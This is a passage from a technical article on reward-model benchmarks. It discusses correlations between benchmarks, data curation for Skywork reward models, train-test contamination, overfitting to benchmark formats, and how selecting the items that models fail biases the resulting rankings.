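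| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |

The smallest V2 model trails the older Skywork model by 8 points on RewardBench but beats it by 3.5 points on the newer tests.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models a researcher includes. Across the eight older open reward models in the paper's main comparison, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlate at 0.84, but RM-Bench correlates at only 0.07 with RewardBench and −0.02 with RewardBench 2. Across the eight V2 models, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 correlate at 0.95 and rank the models identically.

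Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the contrast plausibly comes from differences in training data. The V2 models learned from nearly the same data and differ mainly in size and base model, so the stronger ones do better on all three benchmarks. The older models learned from different data and picked up different style biases, which lower scores on RM-Bench much more than on the other two benchmarks.

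A low correlation between two benchmarks among existing models doesn't prevent a generally stronger model from doing well on both. Wang doubted the V2 results partly because it seemed odd that one model could lead on both PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2, when Liu, Zeng and colleagues had found a correlation of just 0.03 between them.

### Better models, longer reasoning and better data

Some of the progress comes from better general-purpose models. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3.5-27B, prompted as an ordinary judge, scores 81.1% on RewardBench 2, 89.8% on RM-Bench and 80.8% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o scores 64.9%, 73.1% and 59.8% on the same benchmarks. Larger models don't always score higher, since Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scores only 67.1% on JudgeBench.

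Reasoning before judging helps most when a judge can work out the answer for itself, but it is not the only way to raise JudgeBench scores. The main V2 model, which gives a score without writing out reasoning, beats o3-mini on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs (76.6% to 67.5%) and mathematics pairs (89.3% to 87.5%). It loses on reasoning (75.5% to 89.8%) and coding (78.6% to 100%).

Newer reward models don't always score higher. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, introduced a new output layer but kept a base model and training data from 2024. Its best scores were 65.7% on RewardBench 2, 68.8% on RM-Bench and 58.6% on JudgeBench, similar to those of reward models from 2024.

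The Skywork results are the best evidence that data matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with a pool of 40 million public preference pairs and selected from it in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of pairs, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. The team trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the pool. If the reward model gave the preferred answer a probability $p$ of being better, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

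$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Each misjudged pair brought in eight others. A correctly judged pair brought in four if the confidence was 60% and one if it was 90%. Language models labelled the new pairs using similar examples that people had checked. The team repeated this cycle eight times and collected about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the rest of the pool without human help.

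Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, whereas training on 290,000 selected pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Annotators improved the reward model by 3.2 points when they had tools and written guidelines, but by 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two answers.

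The RM-Bench results suggest that the selected data mainly improved the detection of errors. The main V2 model scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. By the same rough calculation as before, its correctness margin is 1.64, more than double the 0.67 of the Skywork model that led at launch. Its style bonus is 0.39, about 40% lower than the earlier model's 0.66. However, contamination could produce a similar pattern, because a model that had memorized the right answers would do well in every style.

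### Overlap between training data and test prompts

When RewardBench launched, Lambert and colleagues warned that some developers might have trained on data from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two of its sources. The best-documented overlap instead involved the 80,000 preference pairs that the Skywork team had assembled for an earlier series of models, described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024).

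Many of those pairs came from Magpie, which gives a chat model an empty prompt template and has it generate the user's message. Llama 3.1 405B had generated messages that matched RewardBench prompts, such as a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. In a notice titled *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Lambert suggested that Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts. Some of LLMBar's prompts also came from Alpaca, a popular training set.

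Lambert's script counts a match when two prompts share a run of seven or more words. The Skywork team applied it to other datasets too:

| Preference data | RewardBench items with a match | Share of all 2,985 items | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 26.8% | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 12.8% | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 22.5% | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 15.4% | 445 |

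Of the 673 matches in the first Skywork dataset, 233 were in mathematics, which is 52% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and 297 were in code. The code matches probably cover only about 50 problems, because RewardBench repeats each problem in six languages and the script found 44 to 53 matches per language.

The team then removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which produced version 0.2. Lambert marked the affected models on the leaderboard. The team's two reward models scored slightly higher after being retrained on the cleaned data, rising from 92.5% to 93.1% and from 93.8% to 94.3%. Removing every remaining match made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that many of the removed pairs had preference labels that conflicted with RewardBench's.

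This overlap therefore did not explain the high scores. A shared prompt reveals less than a shared pair, since the training data may contain different answers to the prompt. A reward model can learn the right result for a mathematics problem from those answers, but it isn't trained on the benchmark's labels.

Other overlaps may matter more. Lambert lists several published examples, including NuminaMath with MATH and Evol-CodeAlpaca with HumanEval. MATH and HumanEval are closely related to sources that reward model benchmarks use. A search for shared words can also miss contamination. Wang points out that such a search would miss a paraphrased question or reordered options, and Lambert describes training problems that keep a test question's wording but change its numbers.

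Researchers can reduce the risk of contamination by testing on data the model is unlikely to have seen in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released at most a month before the base model, which leaves little time for them to enter its training data. This doesn't help if the benchmark reuses old prompts, or if the developer adds preference data later. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) draws its test items from the validation portions of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training.

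### Testing for memorised features

The Skywork team has not released its V2 training data, so outsiders can't search it for matches. Wang tested for them indirectly. JudgeBench's knowledge questions include an instruction to write the chosen letter five times. This instruction doesn't affect which answer is right, so Wang removed it from the prompts and removed the repeated letters from the answers.

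Four Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, but the 40-million-pair model lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%. This put it below the main V2 model, which fell from 74.7% to 70.1%. Its extra 14 million training pairs seem to have given it an advantage that depended on JudgeBench's format.

The test is suggestive but small, with 154 pairs. A drop of 13.6 points is a net loss of 21 correct verdicts, compared with seven for the main V2 model. Every model lost some accuracy, so the repeated letters may also make an answer easier to interpret, even for a model that hasn't seen the format before. Wang concludes that the 40-million-pair model is substantially more overfitted to these questions than the others, but says only that it may have trained on benchmark data.

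RewardBench 2 provides some evidence against contamination. It appeared only weeks before the V2 paper, and the team had already run its experiments on an early version of the data by then. The main V2 model still beat the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model by 12 points on RewardBench 2. The gain was 28 points on RM-Bench, which had been public for nine months, but the two benchmarks differ too much to attribute the larger gain to contamination.

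### Learning a benchmark's conventions

A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its test items. In October 2024, the Skywork team raised its RewardBench score to 96.8% by filtering and extending its data. It held back the new models, partly because it couldn't tell whether the gain reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a judge's score can rise when it is given a benchmark's conventions. The researchers took 100 labelled cases from each domain of RewardBench 2 except Ties and had a language model write instructions based on them. They then tested judges on the remaining cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores improved as follows, in percent, with no change to its parameters.

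| Domain | Ordinary prompt | With learned instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1 | 84.4 | 15.3 |
| Focus | 88.6 | 92.3 | 3.7 |
| Math | 70.7 | 84.7 | 14.1 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 45.0 | 76.1 | 31.1 |
| Safety | 68.0 | 96.4 | 28.4 |
| Average | 68.3 | 86.8 | 18.5 |

The largest gains came in the two domains where the labels depend on a particular rule, which a judge asked only for the best answer has to infer. In Precise Instruction Following, the answer that meets the added constraint is right even if another is better written. In Safety, the refusal may always be the right answer.

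A judge should know what counts as better, so the improvement is legitimate. But it means that low scores with an ordinary prompt partly reflected judges not knowing the labelling rules, and some of the later rise came from learning them. A developer whose priorities differ from the benchmark's criteria can't expect an 18-point improvement in use. Benchmark designers could reduce this problem by publishing the criterion for each domain and including it in every judge's prompt.

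Extra information can raise scores further. OpenRS, a judging system with a setup customised for the task, reaches 93.1% on JudgeBench in Chen and colleagues' results. With the same language model, Skill-RM's score rises from 82.1% to 89.7% when it receives evaluation resources prepared for each question. These results are useful for developers who have such resources, but they aren't comparable with scores from judges that see only the prompt and the answers.

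### Restoring difficulty

RewardBench 2 combines new prompts, more candidates and some natural errors, which are harder for reward models to detect than induced ones. The eight older open reward models scored between 17 and 34 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

Part of that drop comes from adding candidates. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 93.1% to 71.8%. Under the normal model used earlier, a reward model that wins 93.1% of pairs would pass about 84% of best-of-4 items, so the extra candidates account for roughly 9 of the 21 points. The remaining 12 come from harder content and the Ties domain. Extra candidates also help separate strong models, because a two-point gap near 94% on pairs becomes a gap of about four points on best-of-4 items.

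A designer can also keep JudgeBench's questions and draw new pairs from a stronger model. This takes little work because the answer keys still apply, and the wrong answers are likely to be more convincing. But the stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so fewer questions yield both a right and a wrong answer, and the model may score lower when it judges its own pairs. The questions also remain public, so new answers can't remove contamination from them.

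Tests for validating benchmarks also become saturated. Chen and colleagues had judges choose among ten answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary judge scored 97.7% and Skill-RM scored 97.8%, while perfect choices would have scored 97.9%. A validation study using that test would find no difference between good judges and excellent ones.

### Keeping the items that models fail

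The quickest way to make a benchmark harder is to run a current model on many candidate items and keep those it gets wrong. For JudgeBench-Pro, Lai and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on 6,200 altered pairs and built the benchmark from the 1,341 it misjudged in both answer orders. Four of the five strong judges they tested scored no better than guessing on the final benchmark, and the average error rate was 25.9 points higher than on the original.

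Selecting the pairs that a model fails concentrates bad items, as it does in image recognition. People found that the two answers gave the same result in 163 of the 1,341 selected pairs, or 12.2%. A language model had estimated the share at 8.5% in a sample of altered pairs before selection. If that rate held for all 6,200 altered pairs, Qwen3-32B failed about 31% of the pairs with matching answers and 21% of the others. This comparison is rough because the two shares come from different checkers.

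Lai and colleagues removed those 163 pairs after at least two annotators reviewed each one. The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. But checking whether two answers match doesn't find every bad label. If the original answer key is wrong, the answers can differ and the worse one can still be labeled as better.

The method also penalises the model that does the filtering. Qwen3-32B would score close to zero on JudgeBench-Pro, although it judged most of the candidate pairs correctly in at least one order. Models that make similar mistakes suffer too. Suppose that the filtering model and another model each fail 20% of the candidate items, and that their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. On the items that the first model failed, the second has an error rate of

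$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = 0.2 + 0.8\rho$$

If the second model's errors are uncorrelated with the filter model's, it scores 80% on the selected items. With a correlation of 0.3 it scores 56%, and with 0.6 it scores 32%. All three versions of the second model are equally accurate on the full set, so the new benchmark ranks them only by how strongly their errors correlate with the filter model's.

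The 54-point gap between Doubao-Seed-1.6 and GPT-4o on JudgeBench-Pro is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-4o may be much more vulnerable to the added biases, or its errors may resemble Qwen3-32B's. GPT-4o also wrote the answers in 350 of the 620 original pairs, which may have put it at a further disadvantage.

A designer can limit these effects by filtering with models from several families and keeping only the items that most of the models fail. People should check the labels after filtering, when bad items are most concentrated. Publishing results on a random sample of the unfiltered items would show whether a model's low score reflects weak judgement or similarity to the filters.

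### A harder ranking test and private data

IF-RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark of instruction following, shows that saturated scores on older tests don't mean that reward models can judge everything. It covers single requests, longer conversations and system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. The score is Kendall's correlation, which compares a model's ranking of answers with the correct one. Without ties, it is related to pairwise accuracy by

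$$\tau = 2A - 1$$

so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Chen and colleagues report these results, and the last column converts the average correlation to pairwise accuracy.

| Model | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts | Average | Approximate pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.619 | 0.540 | 0.413 | 0.524 | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 | 76% |
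| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.507 | 0.440 | 0.287 | 0.411 | 71% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 57% |
| RRM-32B | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.072 | 54% |

The Skywork model scores 92.8% on RM-Bench but barely beats guessing on this benchmark. On system prompts, it is right only about 52% of the time. This fits its results on RewardBench 2, where Precise Instruction Following was its weakest domain. General-purpose judges do much better, perhaps because they can check each instruction separately before giving a verdict.

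A harder public benchmark may eventually saturate in the same ways. Wang argues that open test data also creates poor incentives. Developers who publish their training data let others check it for contamination, while those who release only the finished model face little risk of discovery. If leaderboards reward both equally, careful developers may stop competing. Wang proposes labelling each model by how much of its data and method is public, and keeping some test sets private.

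A private test set would be harder to train on, but outside researchers couldn't audit its labels. They found hundreds of suspect items in the existing benchmarks only because those benchmarks were open. Designers could limit contamination and still allow audits by keeping each set of items private while it is in use and publishing it when a new set replaces it.
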